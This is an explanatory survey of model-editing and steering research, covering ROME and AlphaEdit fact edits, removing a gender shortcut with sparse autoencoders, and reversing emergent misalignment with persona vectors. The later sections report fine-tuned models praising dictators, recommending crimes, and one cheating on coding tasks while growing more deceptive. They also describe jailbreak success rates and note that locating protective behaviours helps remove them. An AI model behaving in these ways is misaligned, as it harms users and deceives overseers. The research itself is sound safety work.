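*But is it really in Rome?* shows that a model edited with ROME to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome does not make the connections a person would. If a prompt names the tower, the model writes about Rome. If a prompt asks about sights in Rome without naming the tower, the model still describes the Colosseum, and if a prompt is about Paris, it still puts the tower there. In a similar test, an edit changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model gave English when the prompt used her name but French when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

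The key-value account explains this. The edit changes what the MLP returns for the key that the words "Eiffel Tower" produce. A prompt about Paris produces different keys, and the edit barely changes their values. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME works in only one direction, so the reverse statement needs its own edit.

An edit can also change answers that it should not. The same experiments changed the source of cheese from cow's milk to something else. The French word "fromage" gave the same answer as before, but the new answer became more likely for cheddar, feta and gouda. An edit to "cheddar" sometimes affected other cheeses more than an edit to "cheese" did. After another edit moved the Louvre to Rome, the model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". These were informal tests on a few prompts, mostly with GPT-2, and the results varied with the wording.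 They are enough to show that an edit spreads according to the similarity between keys, not the logical connections between facts.

Part of the problem lies in the original models. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models fail about 40 per cent of questions that combine two facts, even when they can answer both parts separately. One model said that the creator of C. Auguste Dupin was French. Dupin is a fictional French detective, but his creator, Edgar Allan Poe, was American. The researchers found that the intermediate answer, here "Poe", often appeared in the middle layers too weakly or too late to be used. They traced the problem to attention in those layers and corrected it there with an edit similar to ROME's. They report that the correction also helped with other questions with the same first step and had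 little effect on unrelated ones. So a model may not use even a perfectly edited fact when a question requires another step.

It is also unclear what a complete edit would include. If an edit makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, should it also change where the tower's staff live, or which city hosted the 1889 World's Fair? The CounterFact scores cover only rewordings of the edited statement and the same property of similar subjects, so an edit can score well and still leave the model's account of the world inconsistent.

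Damage also builds up when a developer makes one edit after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a steady loss of specificity with both ROME and MEMIT, followed by a sudden collapse. With MEMIT, the gradual phase lasts much longer and a single edit is less likely to cause the collapse, but some edits fail. MEMIT's score for 10,000 edits made together therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it works when a developer corrects errors as users report them. Retraining a few selected MLPs may do less damage. When Guo and colleagues changed 64 facts in four successive groups, the results were slightly more robust than when they changed all the facts at once, though a working model might need far more than four rounds.

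### What null-space editing protects

*AlphaEdit* (2024) aims to prevent damage to other facts by constraining the change to the weights, Δ. If K₀ contains the keys for everything the editor wants to protect, Δ must satisfy ΔK₀ = 0, so the MLP returns the same values as before for those keys. The directions in which the weights can change without affecting those values form the null space. MEMIT instead balances preserving old facts against storing new ones, and may alter both.

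In the Eiffel Tower example, a null-space edit could fully move the tower to Rome while leaving the Louvre in Paris, but it might also change facts that the editor did not list. Suppose the keys for the Louvre and another Paris museum lie in the same plane as the tower's key, 60 degrees to either side of it, so that each overlaps it by half. The simple edit would shift both museums by half. If the editor protects only the Louvre, an edit confined to that plane leaves the Louvre unchanged but shifts the other museum by the full amount, which moves it to Rome with the tower.

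The method also requires that the tower's key not be a mixture of protected keys. If it is, any edit that changes the tower's value also changes at least one of theirs. A real model has so many keys that together they may use every direction. The editor then has to treat directions that the protected keys hardly use as free, which allows small changes to the protected values. In a series of edits, the editor also needs to protect each new fact from later edits.

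Null-space editing therefore addresses specificity and the damage from repeated edits. It does not update implied facts, since the protected keys may include the ones that still place the tower in Paris. It also does not show where a fact is stored. Researchers were still examining AlphaEdit in June 2026, when *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) appeared.

ROME also remains in use, though often without the causal tracing that inspired it. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests whether editing methods can change a model's moral judgements, skipped causal tracing and applied ROME to GPT-2 XL at the default layer in the EasyEdit software package. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that skipping this step does little harm, at least when editing facts, because a layer that works well for one fact usually works well for others.

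## Removing a gender shortcut from a text classifier

Correcting a network that gives the right answers for a bad reason is harder than editing a stored fact, because the developer may not know what the reason is. Suppose that all the nurses in a classifier's training data are women and all the professors are men. The classifier can learn to tell nurses from professors or women from men, and either way it will score well on similar data. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, deliberately built a classifier with this fault, then removed the shortcut by inspecting the features behind its decisions.

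The biographies came from Bias in Bios, a dataset that records each person's profession and gender. The researchers trained the classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses. Developers usually correct a shortcut like this by adding examples that separate gender from profession, such as biographies of male nurses, but Marks and colleagues wanted a method for developers who have none. For testing and for comparison with other methods, they kept a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

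The classifier combined Pythia-70M, a language model with six layers and 70 million parameters, with a linear probe. The language model processed each biography, and the probe used the average of the model's activations in the next-to-last layer to predict "professor" or "nurse". Training on the biographies changed only the probe's weights.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Marks and colleagues first had to split the model's activations into parts that a person could interpret. They trained sparse autoencoders to do this. A sparse autoencoder has two halves:

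1. The encoder takes an activation vector x and gives every feature in its dictionary a strength, fᵢ. It computes a weighted sum of the entries of x for each feature and replaces negative results with zero.
2. The decoder rebuilds the vector from those strengths. Each feature has a fixed direction, vᵢ, and the rebuilt vector is x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b, where b is the same for every input.

Training adjusts both halves to reduce this loss:

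L = ‖x − x̂‖ + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features. Marks and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so a feature with a strength of 1 adds 0.1 to the penalty, and using it lowers the loss only if it reduces the distance by more than 0.1. Every direction has a length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

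The penalty is needed because the dictionary is so large. Each vector in Pythia-70M has 512 entries, and each dictionary has 64 times as many features, or 32,768. Countless combinations of that many directions would rebuild the vector, and most would be meaningless. The penalty favours combinations with little total activity. In the residual stream, an average of 54 to 108 features were active at once, depending on the layer. If the model stores many features in superposition and uses few at a time, the features found this way may be the ones it uses.

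Marks and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in each layer of Pythia-70M, using about 2 billion tokens from The Pile, a large collection of general text. They followed the method in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

A rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly. In Pythia-70M, the part left over accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variation in the activations. The researchers added this part back in, because running the model on the rebuilt vectors alone would have made its predictions worse even before they removed anything. Removing feature i then subtracts fᵢvᵢ from the vector and leaves the rest unchanged, including whatever the dictionary failed to capture.

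Training produces features without names, so a person has to label each one by looking at the passages where it is most active and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is removed. One feature in Pythia-70M was active on words about women in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. Another was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

Marks and colleagues asked volunteers from a machine learning community to rate how interpretable neurons and features were, from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 33 and randomly chosen features 53. The features most important to the profession classifier averaged 82, compared with 36 for the most important neurons. The raters often labelled a feature by its topic and overlooked grammar, so they might call a feature for plural nouns "politics".

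### Choosing which features to remove

The dictionaries for Pythia-70M contain about 600,000 features, far too many for anyone to inspect, so Marks and colleagues looked for the few that the classifier depended on. They used gradients to estimate how much removing each feature would change the classifier's loss, because removing the features one at a time and measuring the change would have taken too long. Suppose a feature has a strength of 2, and the loss falls at a rate of 0.3 per unit as the feature gets stronger. Removing the feature should then raise the loss by about 0.6. A single backward pass through the network gives this rate for every feature.

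The rate can change as the feature gets weaker, which makes the simple estimate too low in the earliest layers. Marks and colleagues corrected for this by measuring the rate at ten strengths between zero and the original value. They added up each feature's effects over the tokens in a biography, averaged the totals over many biographies, and kept the 67 features whose average effect passed a threshold.

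The same procedure estimates the connections between features, so the result is a circuit. Marks and colleagues tested such circuits on a grammar task, in which the model chooses a singular or plural verb. Fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because some of the components were the leftover errors, which nobody can interpret and which may contain a lot of information. The grammar circuit that the researchers labelled in full had 86 components and accounted for only 21 per cent of the performance.

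The researchers then inspected the 67 features in the profession circuit by hand and judged that 55 had nothing to do with being a nurse or a professor. Many detected "he", "she" or a woman's name. They rejected the feature for "husband" and "née", for example, and kept the one for "nurse" and "RN". They set all 55 to zero whenever the language model ran, which is a form of steering. In an optional last step, they retrained the probe on the original male professors and female nurses, with the 55 features still set to zero. They call the procedure SHIFT.

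### Accuracy on profession and gender

The table gives results on the balanced set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman". A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50 per cent. The last column gives the lowest accuracy on profession among the four groups.

| Version of the classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
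|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Probe restricted to 20 keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features removed, chosen by people | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, with the probe retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

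The original classifier was mostly detecting gender. Because the four groups are the same size, the two accuracies are enough to work out how it did on people who fit the pattern in the training data and on people who did not. It correctly classified 99.3 per cent of the male professors and female nurses, but only 24.5 per cent of the female professors and male nurses. Removing the 55 features raised the second figure to 84.5 per cent and lowered the first to 92.5. Most or all of that seven-point loss is what an editor should expect from removing the shortcut, because some biographies are hard to classify without using gender. The classifier trained on balanced data scored about the same, 92.4 per cent, on the male professors and female nurses.

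The probe restricted to keywords is the most useful comparison for a developer with no balanced data. The researchers chose 20 words related to the two jobs, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and measured how similar each biography's activations were to the activations for each word. They then trained a new probe on only those 20 numbers. This takes much less work than training autoencoders and inspecting 67 features, and it closed most of the gap. SHIFT was still 5 points more accurate on profession before retraining and 10 points more accurate after.

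Two other versions had an unfair advantage, because Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to find the 55 neurons or features that contributed most to predicting gender. The neuron version worked badly, while the feature version matched the overall accuracy of the human choices but did 13 points worse on the worst group. The researchers had also planned to have people choose the neurons, but they dropped this version because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. For example, one neuron responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any word containing a capital letter or number, so they couldn't tell whether to remove it.

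Retraining the probe also tested the edit. Gender still predicted the right answer perfectly in the retraining data, so the probe could have learned to use any information about gender that remained. Its gender score instead fell from 54 to 52 per cent, which suggests that the edit had left little such information for a linear probe to find, at least in the layer that the probe read. Like the retraining tests on deleted facts, this is stricter than checking the edited classifier once.

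### What took the place of separate examples

This edit seems to have depended on interpreting the network. Nobody could tell from the training data which of the 67 features were a shortcut, because gender and profession coincided in every example. An automatic search for features that help classify those biographies would have kept all 67. A person could identify the shortcut features only by knowing what each feature represented and what the classifier was for.

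However, some of the information needed to distinguish gender from profession still came from data. The autoencoders learned from general text, where many women are not nurses and many nurses are not women, and the labellers used passages from the same collection. The method therefore needs unlabelled text in which the two properties occur separately, but not labelled examples of the task. This is an advantage because general text is plentiful. The method would help less with a shortcut that rarely appears in such text, such as a formatting habit of the one hospital that supplied a set of medical records.

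Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT doesn't require a developer to know the unwanted signal in advance. In this experiment they did know it, because they had put it there, and gender is unusually easy to recognise from a list of example passages. They might have misjudged whether a feature that responds to a slight difference in writing style was relevant. The experiment doesn't settle how well people can make these judgements when nobody has told them what to look for.

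The side effects are also easy to count only because the classifier performs a single task. A chatbot that lost the same 55 features might choose the wrong pronoun or misread a sentence about someone's husband, and the figures in the table would not measure these errors. Editing one circuit is not always enough, either. When Marks and colleagues searched automatically for other behaviours in Pythia-70M, they found that it predicts "to" before a verb by two separate routes, one for phrases like "excited to" and another for phrases like "asked us to", so removing one would leave the other working.

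### Larger models and simpler methods

Golden Gate Claude, a model that kept bringing up the bridge, was an early use of sparse autoencoders on a large commercial model. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, reports that Anthropic added the direction of the bridge feature to Claude 3 Sonnet's activations for every word, and let the public try the result for 24 hours in May 2024. The demonstration is good evidence that the direction has the effect its label suggests. As an edit, it was not at all specific, since it was meant to affect every answer. Lee also reports that the dictionary included features for deception, racism and bomb-making. Someone might want to suppress one of these, but doing so without harming anything else would be much harder than making a model talk about a bridge.

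A developer can also make a model talk about a bridge by asking it to, so features are worth using only if they work better than simple methods, and often they don't. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering language models, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes on a rap verse that mocks the field, mentions this result and a wider complaint that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis. Also in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, before it announced its change of course.

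These results do not contradict those of Marks and colleagues, because the tasks differ. In a steering benchmark, the experimenter names a concept for each method to produce, so a simple method can start from examples of that concept. SHIFT is meant for cases where nobody has named the unwanted concept or collected examples of it, which is where a list of features to look through is most useful. The keyword probe shows that even in such cases, a simple method may achieve most of the improvement.

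Feature labels are less reliable than early demonstrations suggested. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God". On closer inspection, such a feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection. Removing it to stop a model from discussing God would also change things the label doesn't suggest. The usual summary scores offer limited protection against such mistakes. Researchers who trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, concluded that common scores are often not enough to show whether a dictionary has captured anything a model learned.

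Astral Codex Ten also reports that different teams who mapped the same model got different results. The loss function makes some disagreement likely. Suppose a model represents "woman" and "nurse" by directions at right angles, and both are present with a strength of 1. A dictionary with a feature for each rebuilds the vector exactly and has a penalty of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A dictionary with one feature for "female nurse", pointing halfway between the two, also rebuilds it exactly, but that feature needs a strength of only √2, so the penalty is 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.14.

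If the pair is common in the text and the dictionary has room, training can therefore produce the combined feature, even though the model represents the two properties separately. A larger dictionary has room for more combinations and may divide the same activations differently. Removing the combined feature would discard information about nursing, but keeping it would preserve some of the shortcut. Marks and colleagues seem to have had mostly clear choices about which features to remove, but the choices might have been harder with another dictionary for the same model.

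How much this matters depends partly on what one expects a dictionary to capture. According to the strong feature hypothesis, a network's activations consist entirely of features like these, so a good enough dictionary would describe everything the network represents. Critics of the hypothesis accept that some features are real but doubt that they make up the whole. The leftover 1 to 15 per cent in Pythia-70M is compatible with both views, because it may consist of features the dictionary missed or of something no list of features would capture. Chris Olah of Anthropic, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, has suggested that a large part of neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". SHIFT can work under either view, because it requires only that the unwanted features be real and that people can recognise them. Guaranteeing that nothing else had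 changed would require something much closer to the strong hypothesis to be true.

### Whether the neurons were readable all along

Researchers began using sparse autoencoders because they thought neurons were too tangled to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief was largely mistaken. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability and was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He had helped establish the older view, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis, with a technical paper to follow.

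Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years researchers cited it as evidence that networks pack unrelated things together. Cammarata looked at the images again for something they might share and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. Between them, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* and IBTimes UK report that it also responds to fox faces, pool tables and V-shaped flames, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The network has more than a hundred neurons for shapes shared by different kinds of object.

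Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. A neuron starts with one meaning and acquires related ones, which can lead to more. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron detected two unrelated things. Another neuron responded to words starting with "pr", to strings of random-looking characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali. The characters turned out to be encoded "pr" words.

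He also blames the design of the older networks. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 per cent are easy to interpret in a version that is no larger and was trained on the same data, but has the architectural improvements used in later networks. If this holds up, at least some of the difficulty came from design faults that engineers have since fixed for other reasons, rather than from a shortage of neurons.

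His evidence for language models is more preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, a neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and he judges these two poles separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the essay and the reactions to it, Zvi warns against comparing the 90 per cent with the 1.7 per cent of neurons explained in an earlier project of Cammarata's, because the two figures measure different things.

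The fairest comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the 307,200-neuron model that the earlier project studied at OpenAI in 2023. With modern AI tools, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons, according to Hindustan Times. The margin of error is about 4 points, so chance cannot account for the difference, but the standard of judgement might. If a neuron with several loosely related meanings counts as having one, the percentage will rise even if the neuron is no easier to predict.

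IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", because its definition of a single meaning is too loose and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also objects that the account is incomplete. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and accurate labels on both would not reveal the danger, so knowing what neurons respond to is far from enough to predict what a model will do.

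Others were more enthusiastic or more dismissive. Zvi quotes two OpenAI employees who thought the essay might be remembered as a historic moment, and another observer who noticed that most of the excitement came from people outside interpretability. MIT Technology Review, as summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), reported that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. It also cited Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. That estimate can be true even if most neurons have good labels, because a model's behaviour depends on how millions of them interact.

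Work on neurons had revived before the essay. The title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) states a claim that would undercut a main argument for dictionaries, that a circuit of neurons has to be very large. Marks and colleagues found neurons unreadable in a very small model, while Cammarata thinks larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, so both could be right. Someone could test Cammarata's view by giving a large modern model the same gender shortcut and asking people to choose which neurons to remove.

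Even if Cammarata is right that neurons combine similar things, editing a neuron may have just as many side effects. Deleting the V-shape neuron to weaken a network's recognition of cars would also weaken its recognition of cats and foxes. But the editor could foresee such effects more easily. An editor who has worked out that the neuron detects V shapes can predict that deleting it will affect pool tables without testing any images of them. If neurons combined things arbitrarily, the editor could find out what else the neuron does only by trying more inputs.

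Cammarata suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding one part of it, because each neuron that researchers explain limits the possible explanations for its neighbours, as in a crossword. He doubts that "deception", for example, is a single thing that a developer could find and switch off, and expects it to consist of many smaller parts. That would put him close to the researchers who want a near-complete account of a network. Marks and colleagues' edit suggests that a near-complete account may not always be necessary. They labelled 67 features out of about 600,000 and got nearly the same result as training on balanced data, though their classifier had only two possible answers.

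## Reversing a harmful character produced by training

The gender shortcut affected one classifier with a single task, but a fault that a chatbot picks up in training can spread to conversations on quite different subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took well-behaved language models and trained them further on 6,000 examples of insecure code, none of which mentioned the security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that they also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

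### How far the fault spreads

The size of the effect depends on the model and the questions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original rates as roughly 20 per cent of answers for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 4.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected. Nadaf notes that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance.

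*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise in two controls, one with examples of secure code and the other with insecure code presented as educational material. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause it. The effect seems to depend on what the answers imply about the assistant giving them, and hiding flaws from users implies a bad character.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help. Emergent misalignment therefore differs from an ordinary jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. A developer who tested only the model's refusals could miss the problem.

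*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

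The training method also affects how often misalignment appears. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. With LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them, 3.4 per cent of answers were misaligned. When they let every weight change, the rate was 0.3 per cent. Full training does not always prevent misalignment, however. With bad medical advice as the training data, it produced misaligned answers about 22 per cent of the time.

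### Finding the toxic persona

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o's features before and after the harmful training. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer:

1. They ran the original and retrained models on 44 questions that tend to reveal misalignment, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen.
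2. They took 1,000 features with large increases and steered the original model with each one, adding the feature's direction to its activations.
3. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 per cent of the answers coherent.
4. They subtracted those features in the misaligned models to see whether the bad behaviour declined.
5. They read the passages on which each feature was most active.

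The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreaks that tell a chatbot to play a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) puts the reduction in misalignment from steering such features at around 85 per cent.

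Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on. Further training on bad advice then strengthens a malicious character, because making that character more active is an easy way to make bad advice more likely. The model also takes on the character's other habits. Some reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, sometimes referred to themselves as having a "bad boy persona" after similar training, which supports this account.

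Still, no single feature or direction controls all forms of misalignment. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not reduce its factual accuracy. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce its accuracy. In Qwen2.5-32B, Drake and Eberstadt found that the directions for misalignment from insecure code and from bad medical advice had an overlap of only 0.27, where 1 means identical. Deleting the insecure-code direction did not repair the model trained on bad medical advice. An editor therefore can't assume that deleting a direction found in one misaligned model will repair another.

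The main finding has held up in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models in the opposite direction brought their rate of misaligned answers nearly back to its original level. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

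### Repair with a few good examples

Wang and colleagues also repaired the model trained on insecure code without using any of these features. They trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples in each, and the misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent, which was one ambiguous answer. Training it on good health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5 per cent.

This repair therefore did not require reading the model's internals. A developer needed only a test that detected the problem and a small set of good examples. But the model repaired with health advice was more likely than the other repaired model to keep writing insecure code, so the health advice seems to have suppressed the wider bad behaviour more than the insecure coding itself. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

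The same treatment can also fail. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that a round of training on harmless answers reduced misalignment in models that work with images as well as text, but left much of it. Steering the models at run time helped less.

The features were more useful for detecting misalignment early. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. Misalignment appeared in their tests when a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad, but the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active when 5 per cent of the examples were bad. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

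Wang and colleagues describe this as a fairly easy case. They already knew what bad behaviour to look for and had questions that produced it. The harmful training was also short enough that most of the model's features had probably changed little. A developer looking for an unknown fault after months of training would have none of these advantages.

### Computing a persona vector

Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme developed a simpler way to find such a direction in 2025, which doesn't require a sparse autoencoder. To find the direction for "evil", for example, they ask the model a set of questions twice, once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be helpful. Another model checks the answers, and they keep the questions where both instructions worked. They then average the activations over each set of answers and subtract:

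e = (average for the evil answers) − (average for the helpful answers)

The result, e, is a persona vector. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the procedure can start from just a description of the trait in ordinary language.

Developers can use the vector before training to flag examples whose activations lie far along it, since these may strengthen the trait. They can also subtract it from the activations while the finished model runs. A third, less intuitive use is to add the evil vector to the activations during training and remove it afterwards.

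Preventative steering shifts a model's activations towards a harmful trait during training, so that the weights don't change to produce the same shift. Suppose a model could fit a set of bad examples best if its activations moved 2 units towards "evil". Ordinary training would change the weights until they produced those 2 units. If a program adds them during training, the weights don't have to produce them, and when the program stops, the model is no more evil than before. Real training is less tidy, but the method relies on the same principle.

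*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) compared adding a hallucination vector during training with subtracting it at run time. After being trained on 1,000 facts about events later than its original training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 93 per cent of questions about those facts correctly but was more willing to invent things. Subtracting the vector at run time brought invention back to its original level, but reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37 per cent and substantially lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during training controlled invention equally well, left accuracy on the new facts at 79 per cent and preserved the MMLU score.

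### Competing with better data

Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with methods that don't require reading activations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of bad examples: insecure code, and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. The table gives averages over the four sets. The last column shows how often the model gave bad answers in the subject it was trained on, which measures whether the defence let it learn the narrow task.

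| Defence during training | Misaligned on general questions | Incoherent on general questions | Bad answers in the training subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Persona vector for "evil" | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Instruction to be evil | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| 5% extra good examples, selected | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The instruction to be evil works on the same principle as the vector. In this method, called inoculation prompting, the developer includes the instruction in every training prompt and leaves it out afterwards. For the last row, Kaczér and colleagues selected harmless examples to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than several misaligned models did. These examples prevented almost as much misalignment as the persona vector and interfered less with learning the task, although the answers were less coherent.

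The persona vector also failed in a test of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Training normally raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66 to 91 per cent. With the evil vector added at the strength used above, accuracy fell to 38 per cent, while mixing in good examples did not harm accuracy.

Samyani and colleagues (2026) got better results from the vector in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*. It prevented emergent misalignment as well as inoculation prompting did, and on average the models misbehaved less when later instructed to be evil. But the untreated models had misalignment rates of only 2.6 and 1.4 per cent, and a reader objected that eight test questions were too few to establish such small differences.

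Tests of general ability also cannot fully show whether an intervention changes only the intended trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on examples that encourage hallucination while adding the hallucination vector. Scores for general knowledge and coherence barely changed, but the models' refusal behaviour changed more. At the strongest setting, one set of attempts to obtain harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 4 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent, while the model still showed the hallucination trait strongly.

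This side effect was welcome, and much of it may have come from preventing the training examples from weakening refusals. But nobody was trying to change refusals, and the change was not always an improvement. With a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the success rate of the same attacks on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 8 to 12 per cent. Tang and colleagues ran each test once, so the smaller changes are uncertain. They also suppressed the traits less than Chen and Arditi did, perhaps partly because they steered only one layer rather than all of them.

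### Blocking a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, deletes chosen directions instead of adding to them. On every pass during training, but not afterward, a program removes the part of the activations along those directions. If a change to the weights would make the model more evil, the program deletes its effect on the activations before it can affect the answer. The change then does not lower the error, so training does not push the weights toward it.

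The directions can come from a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. Drake and Eberstadt report that the method reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

Deleting a direction is different from steering away from it. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a misalignment direction while they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. This raised misalignment from about 24 to 50 per cent, while subtracting random directions left it the same or lowered it. In the earlier example, subtracting 2 units during training would force the weights to supply 4, and all 4 would remain when the subtraction stopped. An editor who subtracted the right direction during training, expecting the same effect as at run time, would therefore have made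 the model worse.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a milder method. It selects features that affect misalignment and adds a penalty to the training loss when they move in the harmful direction. The best variant reduced emergent misalignment by 95 per cent, and the model performed better on its training task.

### Turning a direction into a weight edit

Steering at run time changes the activations for every token, whether or not the behaviour is relevant to it. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a steering direction to decide which weights to change instead. They compute the direction, v, from the difference between answers that show a trait and answers that don't. They then consider each attention head and neuron separately and add this to its output weights, W:

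ΔW = λv̂k̂ᵀ

This is a rank-one change, like ROME's edit to a fact. The vector v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and it confines the change in the component's output to the chosen direction. The vector k̂ is Wᵀv scaled to length 1, and it makes the edit strongest on inputs for which the component already writes strongly along v.

The number λ sets the size of the edit. It depends on g, the cosine of the angle between v and the component's output for an average input, so g is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they are opposed. A component with a small g gets no edit. For instance, with a threshold of 0.2 and a scale that divides what remains by 0.2, the results are:

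| g | Size of the edit, λ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 |
| −0.4 | −1 |

The method strengthens components that contribute to the trait and weakens those that oppose it. It needs no further training, and the edited model runs on ordinary software without extra computation.

Sun and colleagues compared their edits with three kinds of steering. When performance on unrelated tasks was equal, the edits did better than the best steering method by 17.2 per cent at resisting jailbreaks, 9.8 per cent at preferring true answers and 12.2 per cent at shortening a model's reasoning. The first two traits mostly required changes to a few attention heads, while the third required changes to neurons across many layers. A single steering direction would not have shown this difference. Locating a protective behaviour also helps someone who wants to remove it, as Sun and colleagues' warning about misuse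 implies.
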